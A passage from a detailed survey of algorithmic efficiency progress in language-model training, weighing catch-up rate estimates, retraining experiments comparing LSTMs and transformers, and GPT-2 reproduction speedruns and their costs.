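| 10 | 3 | Mar 2023 to Apr 2024 | 70-fold | 1.2 to 10 million |
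| 15 | 6 | Mar 2023 to Jul 2025 | 11-fold | 8 to 13 |
| 20 | 8 | Mar 2023 to Jul 2025 | 9-fold | 8 to 33 |
| 25 | 7 | Jul 2024 to Jul 2025 | 210-fold | 50 to 320 |
| 30 | 5 | Dec 2024 to Sep 2025 | 17-fold | 14 to 26 |
| 35 | 5 | Jan to Sep 2025 | 26-fold | 21 to 9,500 |
| 40 | 6 | Jan to Sep 2025 | 16-fold | 9 to 17,000 |
| 45 | 6 | Feb to Sep 2025 | 30,000-fold | 3,300 to 210,000 |

Scores of 50 and above had at most two record-setters each, and Scher gave them no weight. Among the rest, he gave the lowest scores less weight because, he explains, higher capabilities matter more and people now rarely make or test very weak models, so recent ones are missing from the data. The weighted average, taken on a logarithmic scale, is a 57-fold fall per year, or a halving about every two months. The median, which includes the scores he gave no weight, is a 16-fold fall per year, or a halving about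 every three months.

The score of 45 accounts for much of the gap between the weighted average of 57 and the median of 16. Its slope of 30,000 times a year comes from six models released within seven months and is implausible as a real rate of progress. Without that score, the weighted average would be about 25. The median is a better summary because one extreme slope barely affects it.

Scher dropped models one at a time and found that the slopes usually stayed steep, so he concludes that outliers are not the main reason for the fast rates. The lowest figures in the last column support this conclusion, since all are about 8 or more except the one for a score of 10, which has only three record-setters. The highest figures show that the data put only a weak upper limit on the rate. The nine rows are also not independent evidence, because a model trained with little compute that scores 40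 can set a record at every lower score too.

The method is also prone to showing fast progress where there is only noise. It tracks the lowest compute figure so far, so an underestimate of one model's compute can set a record, while an overestimate usually has no effect. Early versions of Scher's analysis gave rates of around 200× per year. He then checked some of the most influential models by hand and found that the database had the wrong compute for a few, including Qwen-3-Omni-30B-A3B and Aya Expanse 8B.

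A line can also start at too high a level of compute. GPT-4, which scored 21.5, is the first model in Scher's data to pass 5, 10, 15 and 20. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo had already reached 8.3 the previous November, but it has no compute estimate. The line for a score of 5 therefore starts with GPT-4, which was far more capable, and probably trained with far more compute, than that score required.

### The argument over Grok 3 and Llama 3.1

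When Scher posted his analysis online, one critic objected that two models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, were driving the result. Many people believe that both developers used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. If so, their models are easier to match with less compute than efficiently trained models are. The critic proposed reporting separate rates for catching up with Grok or Llama and for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini.

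Scher reran the analysis without the two models. The weighted average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The critic accepted that the original claim was wrong, but said the average had still changed a lot for an analysis that dropped only two models. The critic also thought the main problem remained, which was that the results cover too wide a range and depend too much on choices that should not matter. For instance, when Scher kept only the compute estimates that Epoch AI labels "confident", the rates for individual scores ran from 1.2 to 19,000 times a year, with a median of 13.

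Scher agreed that nobody should be confident in a particular number, but argued that most of the range lay above the 3× a year he had previously believed. The critic agreed that 3× was too low for catch-up progress, so by the end they disagreed mainly about how much this method adds. Scher's overall estimate, which also draws on other studies, is 20× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

The critic's proposal to separate the two kinds of catch-up is still good, but closed developers publish too little for anyone to carry it out properly. For example, Scher's data don't include OpenAI's o1 because it has no good public compute estimate. o1 would have been the first model at Grok 3's level and plausibly used less compute, but Grok 3 is counted as the first instead. Including o1 could have made the line for a score of 45 less steep.

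### Two forecasts for September 2026

Scher also made a testable prediction. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis index, and Epoch AI estimated its training compute at 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher predicted that a year later the least compute used to train any model scoring 65 would be about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, or 20 times less, with an 80% interval of 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24. The critic forecast 3 × 10^23, or about 13 times less, with an interval of 6 × 10^22 to 10^24. The two forecasts are close despite the disagreement about method, although the critic added that such a target tends to overstate true catch-up progress.

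Artificial Analysis has since changed the index, so a score of 65 no longer means the same thing. Top models scored 50 or below on version 4.0, compared with 73 on the previous version, according to VentureBeat. On 6 August 2026, less than eight weeks before the deadline, Artificial Analysis (2026) put the leading model, Claude Opus 5, at 63, so no model of any size had reached 65 on the scale then in use. Further versions have followed, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now describes version 5.0.1, with nine tests. Raschka's online gallery of language models lists the scores from each version separately.

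A score of 65 on the current index therefore can't settle the forecasts. A fair test would run the old ten benchmarks on recent small models, or score DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp on the current index and use that score as the target.

It would also require the training compute of the small models. In August 2026 Willison highlighted Qwen 3.8 27B, which has 27 billion parameters and scored 52, one point behind models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters. That score is probably well above the level of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. But for a model of that size, Scher's central forecast implies only about 1.2 trillion tokens of training text, and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, trained an earlier one on 18 trillion. If Alibaba used 18 trillion tokens again, and all the parameters are active, Qwen 3.8 27B took about 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is above both forecasters' intervals. A model that fulfilled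 either forecast would have to be less capable and trained with much less compute.

### Training for the test

All these estimates assume that a score means the same thing for an early model and a late one. As with perplexity, training on material that resembles a test can raise the score. The test questions can also end up in the training data, which is known as contamination. Later models have had more opportunity for both. If a small model from 2025 matches GPT-4's score partly because its developer prepared it for the test, the efficiency gain looks larger than it is.

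The choice of tests can have the same effect even if nobody games them. Scher acknowledges that the index probably favoured recent models because it gave a lot of weight to tasks that involve using software tools, which hardly anyone trained models to do two years earlier. He thinks this is acceptable for measuring how little compute developers need to build a model that is useful today, which he distinguishes from measuring how much compute a fixed set of capabilities requires.

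Of these studies, only the Rosetta Stone paper measured this bias. It classed a benchmark as a target if any of eight leading developers had publicly reported a score on it. It estimated the models' capabilities once from nine target benchmarks and once from ten others, using only tests from 2024 or later so that the two groups were similarly difficult. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the target benchmarks, or about a fifth of a year's progress. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences as large, so the result was not statistically significant.

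If real, a difference of 0.12 would be equivalent to a factor of two in compute at the paper's average k. If it had built up over two years, the true rise in b would be 0.06 a year smaller than it appears, and the central estimate would fall from 6 to about 4 times a year. The test is too weak to rule this out, because it uses only 19 benchmarks and a published score is a poor guide to what a developer trained on. The team also did not check whether recent models trained with little compute benefit more than older models trained with more, which would bias an estimate of efficiency. Preparation for benchmarks could therefore explain part of the gap between 3 and 16 times a year, but there is no good evidence that it explains most of it.

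### Using the length of tasks

Whitfill, who criticised the perplexity study, also produced his own estimate with Ben Snodin and Joel Becker. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* measures capability by time horizon, a metric from the testing organisation METR. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that the model completes 50% of the time.

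Their calculation has the same structure as the Rosetta Stone one. If time horizon is a power of effective compute, then

growth in efficiency = (growth in time horizon)/γ − growth in training compute

where γ is the percentage rise in time horizon from 1% more training compute. They estimate γ at about 0.45, so doubling compute makes the time horizon about 37% longer. METR's time horizons doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025, a continuous growth rate of 1.19 a year. Dividing by γ gives growth of about 2.6 a year in effective compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker attribute 1.265 of this to efficiency, which is 3.5 times a year, and most of the rest is growth in training compute.

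The 95% interval runs from about 2 to 37 times a year. The result is sensitive to γ, just as the Rosetta Stone result is sensitive to k. With the other figures unchanged, a γ of 0.40 would give about 5 times a year, and 0.50 would give 2.8.

The estimate of γ is based on only two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Time horizons for the Llama models were measured directly, but with less care than METR usually takes. Those for the Qwen models were inferred from benchmark scores, so the estimate still has some of the problems of benchmarks.

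They also treat both families as nearly free of distillation, whereas the Rosetta Stone team left Qwen 2.5 out of its main estimate because of distillation or synthetic data. If the smaller Qwen models learned from larger ones, they are better than their own compute would suggest, so γ is too low and the estimate of progress is too high. On the other hand, the data show some sign that returns to compute diminish for larger models. That would make γ lower for leading models than for the two families on average, and efficiency progress faster than a factor of 3.5 a year.

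### Ho's overall estimate

Ho assessed all these results in a 2026 survey for Epoch AI's newsletter. He distrusts the direct method because each line depends on a handful of AI models, and the statistical models because their assumptions may be wrong. No estimate fully captures gains from post-training, because developers publish too little about the compute they use for it. Ho is more sceptical of the fastest rates because developers train for benchmarks, "but not by that much", since models do get better at things the benchmarks leave out.

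He still thinks efficiency is improving several times a year, partly because different approaches all point to rapid progress. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Rosetta Stone team, Scher, and Whitfill, Snodin and Becker all take compute estimates from Epoch AI, and errors in those estimates could affect all three results.

Ho also gives an example that does not require fitting a trend to dozens of models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 and does far better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. Epoch AI converted this improvement into a multiple of compute using the relationship between compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's non-reasoning models. The resulting estimate was a gain in compute efficiency of 2 to 5 times a year, lower than Scher's median and most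 of the Rosetta Stone estimates.

Ho's best guess is about 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, but he says the estimate might change from day to day. He also finds its implications strange. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so at 10 times a year it should be about a million times more efficient. The two models' algorithms do not look different enough to explain such a large gain, and Ho suspects that much of it came from better data and from a few innovations that save more compute at larger scales.

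## Experiments that retrain old and new architectures

The main evidence for Ho's idea that a few innovations save more compute at larger scales comes from one set of experiments. Gundlach and colleagues trained old and new architectures on the same text, with the same tokenizer and equal tuning effort, and measured how much compute each needed to reach the same loss. They knew the compute of every run, and Whitfill's objection to the statistical studies does not apply because a single team chose both the methods and the budgets.

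The team tested whether known innovations add up to the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues' trend implies up to 2023. Several results changed when they later revised the paper, so accounts of it disagree. In the first version, the innovations explained a 6,930-fold gain by 2023, and in the revised version they explain a gain of about 3,360-fold.

### Networks small enough to retrain

The oldest architecture in the experiments is the LSTM, or long short-term memory network, which was standard for language models before the transformer appeared in 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and passes a running memory from each step to the next. A transformer uses attention, which gives each token direct access to all the earlier ones.

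Gundlach and colleagues compared an LSTM built to the best published practice of 2017, a "Retro Transformer" close to the original design, and a "Modern Transformer" that differs from the Retro one in four ways. The Modern Transformer uses a newer activation function (the nonlinear formula inside each layer) and a newer way of encoding token order, rescales the values passing through the network at a different point, and follows a different schedule for shrinking the training steps.

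In one set of experiments, the team started with a Modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, replaced a single component with an older or alternative one, and retuned the learning rate. Each model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, or about 1.6 × 10^15 FLOP by the 6ND formula. The target was a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version reached. That loss is equivalent to guessing among 200 equally likely tokens, so these models were all very weak.

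In the other set, the team trained each architecture at a range of sizes to see whether the gains change with compute. The transformers had 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs had 1.6 million to 11.2 million.

### Small gains that overlap

Most of the single changes turned out to be worth little:

| Older component | Newer component | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation after each block | Normalisation before each block | 1.87 |
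| SGD, a simple optimizer | AdamW, an adaptive optimizer | 1.67 |
| Sinusoidal position encoding | Rotary position encoding | 1.44 |
| GeLU activation | SwiGLU activation | 1.17 |
| Layer normalisation | RMSNorm, a simpler variant | 1.09 |
| Older learning-rate schedules | Cosine schedule | under 1.05 |

If the separate gains from the four changes multiplied, the Modern Transformer would be 3.55 times as efficient as the Retro one, but Gundlach and colleagues measured only 1.33 times. For the whole path from the LSTM to the Modern Transformer, they measured a 7.9-fold gain, compared with the 21.7-fold gain expected from multiplying the separate gains.

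They explain this by comparing a neural network to a car. A Model T engine might perform far worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the other parts do not suit it. Likewise, removing a component from a modern network can hurt performance more than lacking that component did in the older network. If this is right, multiplying the savings that separate papers report for individual techniques will overestimate the total.

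The size of the effect is doubtful, though, because the single-change gains come from individual training runs, while the 1.33 comes from curves fitted to models of several sizes. In a footnote, Gundlach and colleagues say that individual runs would put the gap between the two transformers at 2.7, only about a quarter below the predicted 3.55. The same method would put the gap between the Modern Transformer and the LSTM at 5.9.

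### An advantage that grows with compute

None of these gains comes anywhere near 22,000. The team therefore asked whether some of them grow with scale. For each architecture they subtracted an estimated irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the best results at each level of compute:

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−a)

A larger exponent a means that loss falls faster as compute C rises. Suppose the transformer has exponent a and the LSTM has a smaller exponent b. Setting their losses equal and solving for the LSTM's compute gives

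gain = constant × C^(a/b − 1)

where C is the transformer's compute. With equal exponents the gain is the same at every scale. With unequal exponents it keeps growing for as long as the power laws hold.

Gundlach and colleagues found clearly different scaling exponents for the LSTM and the Modern Transformer. In the first version of the paper, the transformer's compute advantage was 6.28 times at a loss of 5.3 and 26 times at a loss of 4.4. The Retro and Modern transformers had nearly the same exponent, so the four changes that separate them save about the same proportion of compute at any size tested. The choice of optimizer also made a roughly constant difference.

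A small difference between exponents has a large effect on the transformer's advantage as compute grows. The first version reports an exponent of 0.094 for the transformer. If the LSTM's were 0.070, a/b − 1 would be 0.34, and every tenfold increase in compute would multiply the advantage by about 2.2. Over seven such increases, roughly the gap in compute between these experiments and the training budgets of 2023, the advantage would grow 250-fold.

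### The calculation for 2023

The revised estimate of the gain by 2023 is the product of three factors: 352 × 3.7 × 2.6, or about 3,360 before rounding.

The figure of 352 is the extrapolated advantage of an early transformer over an LSTM, assuming the transformer's developer followed the 2020 advice of Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI. They recommended spending most of any extra compute on a larger model and relatively little on more training text.

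The 3.7 figure is the gain from correcting that advice. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained a model called Chinchilla, found that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion. With 100 times the compute, a developer should train a model 10 times larger on 10 times as much text. Kaplan and colleagues went wrong partly because they used small models and left some parameters out of the count. A developer who followed their advice at large scale would train a model too big for its data.

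Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain instead of measuring it. They assumed that Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law is correct, worked out the loss of a model with Kaplan's balance of parameters and data, and compared its compute with what a properly balanced model needs to reach the same loss. The two recipes are about equally efficient in the range Kaplan and colleagues tested. The gap widens above that range but stays below a factor of 10 for most budgets up to 10^24 FLOP. The gain therefore depends on scale, even though it does not come from a better exponent.

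The team trained its early transformer with a sensible balance of parameters and data, then adjusted the result to estimate how a Kaplan-style model would have done. Errors in this adjustment would not change the total, because a larger Chinchilla correction would mean a smaller advantage for the Kaplan-style transformer over the LSTM, and the product of the two would stay at about 1,300.

The remaining factor of 2.6 covers innovations whose gains the team treats as constant. It roughly equals the measured gain of 1.33 from the changes since 2017 multiplied by 2, the paper's estimate from other studies of the gain from mixture-of-experts models. On a logarithmic scale, the switch from LSTMs to transformers and the Chinchilla correction together make up 88% of the total.

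An overall gain of 3,360-fold over the eleven years from 2012 averages about 2.1-fold a year. It falls short of the statistical estimate of 22,000-fold by a factor of 6.5, while the first version fell short by a factor of 3.2. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenizers and many small innovations could fill the gap. But the statistical estimate is so uncertain that agreement within a factor of 6.5 only weakly confirms either number.

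### How much rests on the exponents

According to Epoch AI, the LSTM runs in the first version stopped below 10^17 FLOP. The calculation for 2023 uses a transformer trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a step that Ho, writing for Epoch AI, calls "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". But if the gain is 3,360-fold, an LSTM would need about 4 × 10^25 FLOP to match that transformer, so the LSTM's fitted curve has to hold for more than eight orders of magnitude beyond the data.

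With exponents of 0.094 for the transformer and 0.070 for the LSTM, the transformer's advantage grows 250-fold over seven orders of magnitude. If the LSTM's exponent were 0.075, the advantage would grow about 60-fold, and if it were 0.065, about 1,300-fold. Changing one fitted exponent by 0.005 therefore changes the result by a factor of four or five. In the revised paper's sensitivity analysis, the estimated gain ranges from 485 to 35,860 times, which includes the 22,000 estimate.

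The estimated gain also depends on the chosen compute budget. The 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP budget comes from a trend across notable AI models, but the largest training runs of 2023 used much more compute. At 10^25 FLOP, the same illustrative exponents would make the gain about ten times larger.

One rough check compares the extrapolation with experimental results from 2017. For that year, the first version extrapolated a 91-fold advantage for the transformer over the LSTM. *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, by a group at the University of Chicago, estimated the transformer's gain from translation results in the original 2017 transformer paper. One older system took 7.7 × 10^19 FLOP, and the base transformer did at least as well with 3.3 × 10^18, a 23-fold gain. Comparing a larger transformer with the same older system on another pair of languages gave a 52-fold gain. These results support a large advantage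 at that scale, but one about two to four times smaller than the extrapolation.

Even this check is loose, because translation is a different task and the older system was an ensemble of several convolutional networks. Ensembles use much more compute for slightly better output, so almost any single model would look efficient by comparison.

Ho wrote in Epoch AI's newsletter that Gundlach's project had been short of compute, and he called for larger experiments that also test data and post-training. Nobody appears to have published one yet. LSTM runs at 10^19 or 10^20 FLOP would help a lot by showing whether the curves keep separating at the same rate, and they would cost far less than a frontier model.

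### Old methods and lost expertise

A retraining experiment is fair only if the old method is tuned as well as the new one. Gundlach and colleagues gave the architectures equal tuning budgets, but that does not guarantee equally good settings, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, while the team found very little published work on scaling LSTMs.

Dropout shows how much a single setting can matter. It randomly switches off parts of a network during training to stop it from memorising a small dataset, and it was standard in the best LSTMs of 2017, but it hurts performance on a large body of web text. When the team turned it off for an LSTM of 3.3 million parameters, the loss fell from 6.5 to 5.9. With an exponent of 0.070, this is worth roughly a sevenfold increase in compute, almost as much as the measured gap between the LSTM and the Modern Transformer.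 The team caught this, but another setting with a similar effect could still be wrong.

The optimizer results call for caution for the same reason. Later work found that the right batch size and momentum nearly close SGD's gap in training transformers, which researchers had long believed was inherent. Gundlach and colleagues used the recommended settings but still found a gap of 1.67 times, and they could hardly scale up a transformer with SGD at batch sizes above 128. They acknowledge that better settings could shrink the gains they measured or change how those gains scale.

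An error that grows with model size would distort the extrapolation most. The team took most of the LSTM's settings from a 10-million-parameter model published in 2017 and used a single layer throughout, though it retuned the learning rate at several sizes. If larger LSTMs need other changes, the measured LSTM curve is too shallow and the results overstate how quickly the transformer's advantage grows. The experiments also left out LSTM variants developed after 2018. This makes sense for a historical comparison, but the results do not show how much recurrent networks could have improved with continued research.

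Some choices could have had the opposite effect. Every transformer processed sequences of only 128 tokens, but attention is appealing largely because it can use text from much further back. Longer sequences might have shown a bigger advantage over the LSTM.

### A second experiment at two sizes

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* also tested directly whether gains depend on scale. It divides innovations into compute-independent ones, which help about equally at any scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help mainly at large scale and may do harm at small scale.

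The Chicago group trained versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Each run lasted 50,000 steps, although full training of the standard model takes about 600,000. The group calculated the gain from a technique as 50,000 divided by the number of steps the altered model needed to reach the baseline's final loss. If the altered model never reached that loss, the group compared the two models at the altered model's best loss.

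| Change to the baseline | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention (faster on the chip, same arithmetic) | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The last two techniques simplify attention to save memory or arithmetic. Both made the smaller model less efficient and, according to the reported gains, left the larger one almost as efficient as the baseline. The group takes this as evidence that the two techniques are compute-dependent.

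But the combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent techniques also changed with scale, falling by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. By the paper's own definition, that makes them poor examples of the category. If the trend continued, there would soon be no gain left, but two model sizes and unfinished training runs are probably too little to establish any trend.

The results for the larger model also contain an inconsistency. It reached a loss of 3.418 with sparse attention and 3.535 with multi-query attention, compared with 3.542 for the baseline. Both variants beat the target within the 50,000 steps, so the stated method should give gains of at least 1, but the paper reports 0.96 and 0.93. Until someone explains the difference, these two figures are weak evidence about how the techniques scale.

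The experiment is more useful for testing whether gains multiply. The product of the three separate gains is 3.65 for the smaller model and 1.92 for the larger, and the measured combined gains were within about 6% of those values. The Chicago results do not contradict the MIT experiments, which tested different techniques, but they suggest that gains do not always overlap heavily.

### The same models, improving by 63% or not at all

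If gains depend on scale, the choice of reference method affects the measured rate of progress as well as the total. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers. The models all use the same methods, but their compute grows about 4.2 times each year, following the historical trend.

Nobody in this example invents anything after the first model, yet the efficiency of these models improves by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. The rate of improvement is zero when the baseline is a dense transformer, which uses all its parameters for every token, because each model has the same twofold advantage over that baseline.

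In Ho and colleagues' equation, efficiency can depend on the date but not on scale, so much of that 63% would appear as an effect of time.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) calculates how much difference this makes, using the first version's figures. From 2017 to 2025, the estimated efficiency gain is 21,400 times if compute grows as it actually did (doubling about every 7 months) and 155 times if compute stays at 10^18 FLOP (doubling about every 13 months). Almost all of the 155-fold gain comes from the one-time switch to transformers, so a developer who already had a transformer in 2018 and stayed at 10^18 FLOP would have gained much less.

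Forecasters should therefore be wary of extending the historical rate over the next few years. Leading developers have already switched from LSTMs to transformers, so further growth in the transformer's advantage over LSTMs does not improve on today's models. A forecast that multiplies expected compute growth by the old efficiency trend still counts this growing advantage as progress.

Forethought notes that scale dependence could also make future progress faster than past progress. With larger compute budgets, researchers may discover the value of methods that look useless in small experiments, just as the transformer's advantage was modest at 10^15 FLOP. A past rate measured at constant compute is little evidence about innovations that nobody has had enough compute to notice. This is a reasonable argument for wider uncertainty, but it gives no estimate of how many such innovations remain.

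### What architecture leaves unexplained

The MIT experiments could not detect gains from better training data, because the team trained every model on the same collection of web text, C4, and measured loss on it too. The experiments also left out post-training. The missing factor of 6.5 between the 3,360 and the 22,000 therefore has to cover better data, tokenizers and every untested innovation since 2012. If better data alone cut compute by much more than a factor of 6.5 on the same measure, either the 3,360 is too high or the 22,000 is too low.

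Scale dependence also explains much less of the fast progress that researchers have measured since 2023. Those studies compare transformers with other transformers, so the factor of 352 does not apply. The remaining factors are 1.33 for the smaller changes since 2017, about 2 for mixture of experts, and less than 10 for the Chinchilla correction at most compute budgets. Their product is less than 30. At the Rosetta Stone paper's central rate of 6 times a year, efficiency would improve by more than that in two years.

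Mixture of experts may explain some of the shortfall, since Forethought cites newer studies in which the architecture's advantage exceeds a factor of 2 and keeps growing with compute. But Ho notes in the Epoch AI survey that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. Scale-dependent innovations do not easily explain that improvement, and he thinks better data is the more likely cause.

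## Reproductions of GPT-2 and experiments on training data

Two public projects that retrain versions of GPT-2, the language model OpenAI released in 2019, help separate the effects of better data from those of better algorithms. Participants must all use the same training text in one project but can change it in the other.

### A race on fixed data

In 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reproduced the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. Training took the equivalent of 45 minutes on eight of Nvidia's H100 chips and reached a loss of 3.28 on held-out text from FineWeb, a public collection of filtered web pages. The NanoGPT speedrun, hosted in the code repository modded-nanogpt, is a contest to reach the same loss with the same data and chips in less time. All record holders publish their code.

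METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors up to March 2026, when the best time was 1.43 minutes, 31 times faster than at the start. Two months later, djdumpling (2026), writing about a project for a Yale class, reported a record of 81.2 seconds.

The contest measures time, so a record can come from running the same arithmetic faster or from needing less of it. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), used AI tools to estimate how many operations each record-setting run took. The number of operations fell almost as fast as the time did. Faster software and fuller use of the chips contributed a factor of only about 1.1 to a total gain of about 30. From 2019 to 2026, the number of operations fell by an average factor of 1.61 a year.

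That rate depends on counting from 2019. Counted over the contest's 22 months alone, a 31-fold gain would be 6.5 times a year. Counting from 2019 is better because the entrants started from a design close to the original GPT-2 and spent much of their effort catching up with published research. In METR's classification, ideas taken directly from existing papers or software account for a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing ideas for 3.0, and inventions made during the contest for 1.6.

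The small contribution from software also depends on the starting point, since Karpathy's code already had fast attention routines and other optimisations in 2024. To estimate earlier gains, Gundlach looked at the largest GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters. It cost roughly $43,000 to $50,000 to train in 2019, and Karpathy reproduced it for $672 in 2024. Chips had become about 10 times cheaper per operation, and the reproduction used about a third of the operations. The remaining factor of a little over 2 is attributed to better software and fuller use of the chips. Gundlach warns that some of the inputs could be wrong by a factor of four, in which case these two improvements may account for almost none of the saving.

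According to METR, Whitfill estimates a total speedup of 707 times on fixed hardware since 2019, and his rate for operations alone, 1.6 to 1.7 times a year, is close to Gundlach's. Over seven years, that rate gives a factor of about 27 to 41. The remaining factor of roughly 20 must have come from lower-precision arithmetic, faster attention routines and similar changes. Nearly all the progress within the contest came from needing fewer operations, but that may well not be true of the years before it.

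Gundlach also compares the speedrun rate of 1.61 times a year with his team's retraining experiments, which imply 1.58 times a year for models trained with about 10^18 FLOP. He calls the match "suspiciously close", and it is probably a coincidence, because the 1.58 is an average over 2012 to 2023 and includes the switch to transformers, which happened before GPT-2. For 2019 to 2023, the years both estimates cover, the experiments predict a total gain of 2.85 times, while the speedrun rate implies 6.77 times. Gundlach suspects that the experiments missed some innovations and that some of the speedrun's gains come from tuning to the benchmark.

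### Gains that stay small

Because the contest uses one model size, one dataset and one target, it rewards any change that gets a run to the 3.28 target sooner. Some of the winning changes are general improvements, such as the Muon optimiser, which developers of much larger models later adopted. Others are learning-rate adjustments that may help only a 124-million-parameter model trained on this dataset. Keller Jordan, who founded the contest, has said some of the changes are unlikely to scale.

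The limited evidence from larger models is fairly encouraging. Gundlach found that gains at 1.5 billion parameters were only slightly smaller than at 124 million. But a model with 1.5 billion parameters is still small, so the comparison can't identify techniques that help only at much larger scale.

Karpathy has tried many of the speedrun's changes in nanochat, his project for training a small chatbot cheaply. In *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* (2026), he reports that some of them did not work there and concludes that "small-scale tuning doesn't transfer". The batch size he had tuned on a 12-layer model was half of what a 26-layer model needed. But a set of changes that an automated research program found on a 12-layer model carried over easily to 24 layers and cut the training time from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

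Progress at this scale is also getting expensive. In a follow-up on the speedrun, METR (2026) estimates that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour.

### GPT-2 for $73

Nanochat has its own race, in which a model must beat the largest GPT-2 on CORE, a combined score from 22 tests of knowledge and reasoning. Because the target is a test score instead of a loss, entrants can change the training text.

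In January 2026, a nanochat model passed GPT-2's score after 3.04 hours of training on eight H100s, which cost about $73. Karpathy puts the cost of training the original GPT-2 at $43,000, for 32 of Google's TPU v3 devices for a week at $8 an hour each. The cost had therefore fallen about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year. By March, the training time had fallen to 1.80 hours, which would cost about $43 at the same hourly price, a thousandth of the original cost.

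Much of this saving has nothing to do with compute efficiency. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggests how the 600-fold fall might break down:

| Source of the saving | Factor | Equivalent yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 1.29 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 | 1.26 |
| Optimisation for the hardware | 2.5 | 1.14 |
| Better data | 8 | 1.35 |
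| All four multiplied | 600 | 2.49 |

The hardware factor comes from Epoch AI's estimate that operations per dollar increase by 30% a year. The other three are guesses. Byrnes says he has never trained a language model and did not check the split in detail. He offers it to show that the 600-fold fall is compatible with his wider view that, apart from the well-tuned transformer itself, better learning algorithms have saved less than a factor of 10 since 2018.

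Even the hardware factor is debatable. Gundlach calculates from list prices and peak speeds that operations became about 11 times cheaper between 2019 and 2024. If so, the other three factors multiply to about 55 instead of 100.

Better algorithms and better data reduce the number of operations, while the other two factors make each operation cheaper. Byrnes's split therefore implies a 40-fold gain in compute efficiency (5 × 8), or 1.7-fold a year.

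### How many times GPT-2 read its data

Checking that 40 directly requires the training compute of both GPT-2 and the $73 run. nanochat's *Leaderboard* gives 4.3 × 10^19 FLOP for the $73 run. GPT-2's parameter count is known, and the size of its training set, 40 gigabytes, suggests about 10.7 billion tokens. But OpenAI never published the number of passes GPT-2 made over that text, so its compute can't be calculated from these figures.

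Epoch AI's notes on GPT-2, which Gundlach quotes, mention one paper that gives 12 passes, based on communication with GPT-2's creators, and another that gives 20 or 100. Epoch AI considers 12 the most credible single value but uses 20, its rough average over the possibilities. The 6ND formula then gives:

| Passes over the data | GPT-2's training compute (FLOP) | nanochat's efficiency gain | Yearly factor |
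|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.2 × 10^21 | 27 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 1.9 × 10^21 | 44 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 9.6 × 10^21 | 222 | 2.2 |

The last row is almost certainly wrong, because a hundred passes would have needed more operations than the hardware could do in a week. Each TPU v3 device could do at most 420 trillion operations a second, so 32 of them could do at most 8.1 × 10^21 in that time. Twelve passes would have used 14% of that maximum and 20 would have used 24%, both believable for 2019.

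Byrnes's figure of 40 falls within the remaining range, and the yearly rate hardly changes between 12 and 20 passes. The uncertainty about the number of passes has more effect on his other factors. Cheaper hardware and better optimisation must together account for a 22-fold saving if there were 12 passes, but only a 13-fold saving if there were 20.

These gains are surprisingly low compared with the speedrun's, given that nanochat borrowed most of its improvements from the speedrun. The speedrun's factor of about 30 excludes better data, while nanochat's 27 to 44 includes it. If better data saved even a factor of 3, the algorithms would account for a factor of only 9 to 15. The comparison is loose because the targets and model sizes differ, but it suggests that much of the speedrun's gain does not carry over to nanochat.

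### Why loss cannot rank datasets

In March 2026 nanochat switched its training text from FineWeb-Edu, a version of FineWeb filtered for educational material, to Nvidia's ClimbMix. The training time needed to beat GPT-2 fell from 2.76 hours to 2.02, a speedup of about 1.4 times. Karpathy had already tried FineWeb, DCLM and Olmo's data without success.

Nanochat's loss on held-out text also fell after the switch, from 0.746 to 0.719 bits per byte. This drop doesn't show whether the model improved, because the held-out text changed too, and some text is easier to predict. A model trained and tested on textbooks can have a lower loss than one trained and tested on forum arguments, even if the second model is more capable.

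Even when every model is tested on the same text, the comparison favours the model whose training data most resembles that text. In the perplexity study, adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to the training data of a GPT-3 reimplementation had this effect. Researchers therefore usually compare datasets by training models on different text with the same recipe and compute, then scoring them on a set of tasks.

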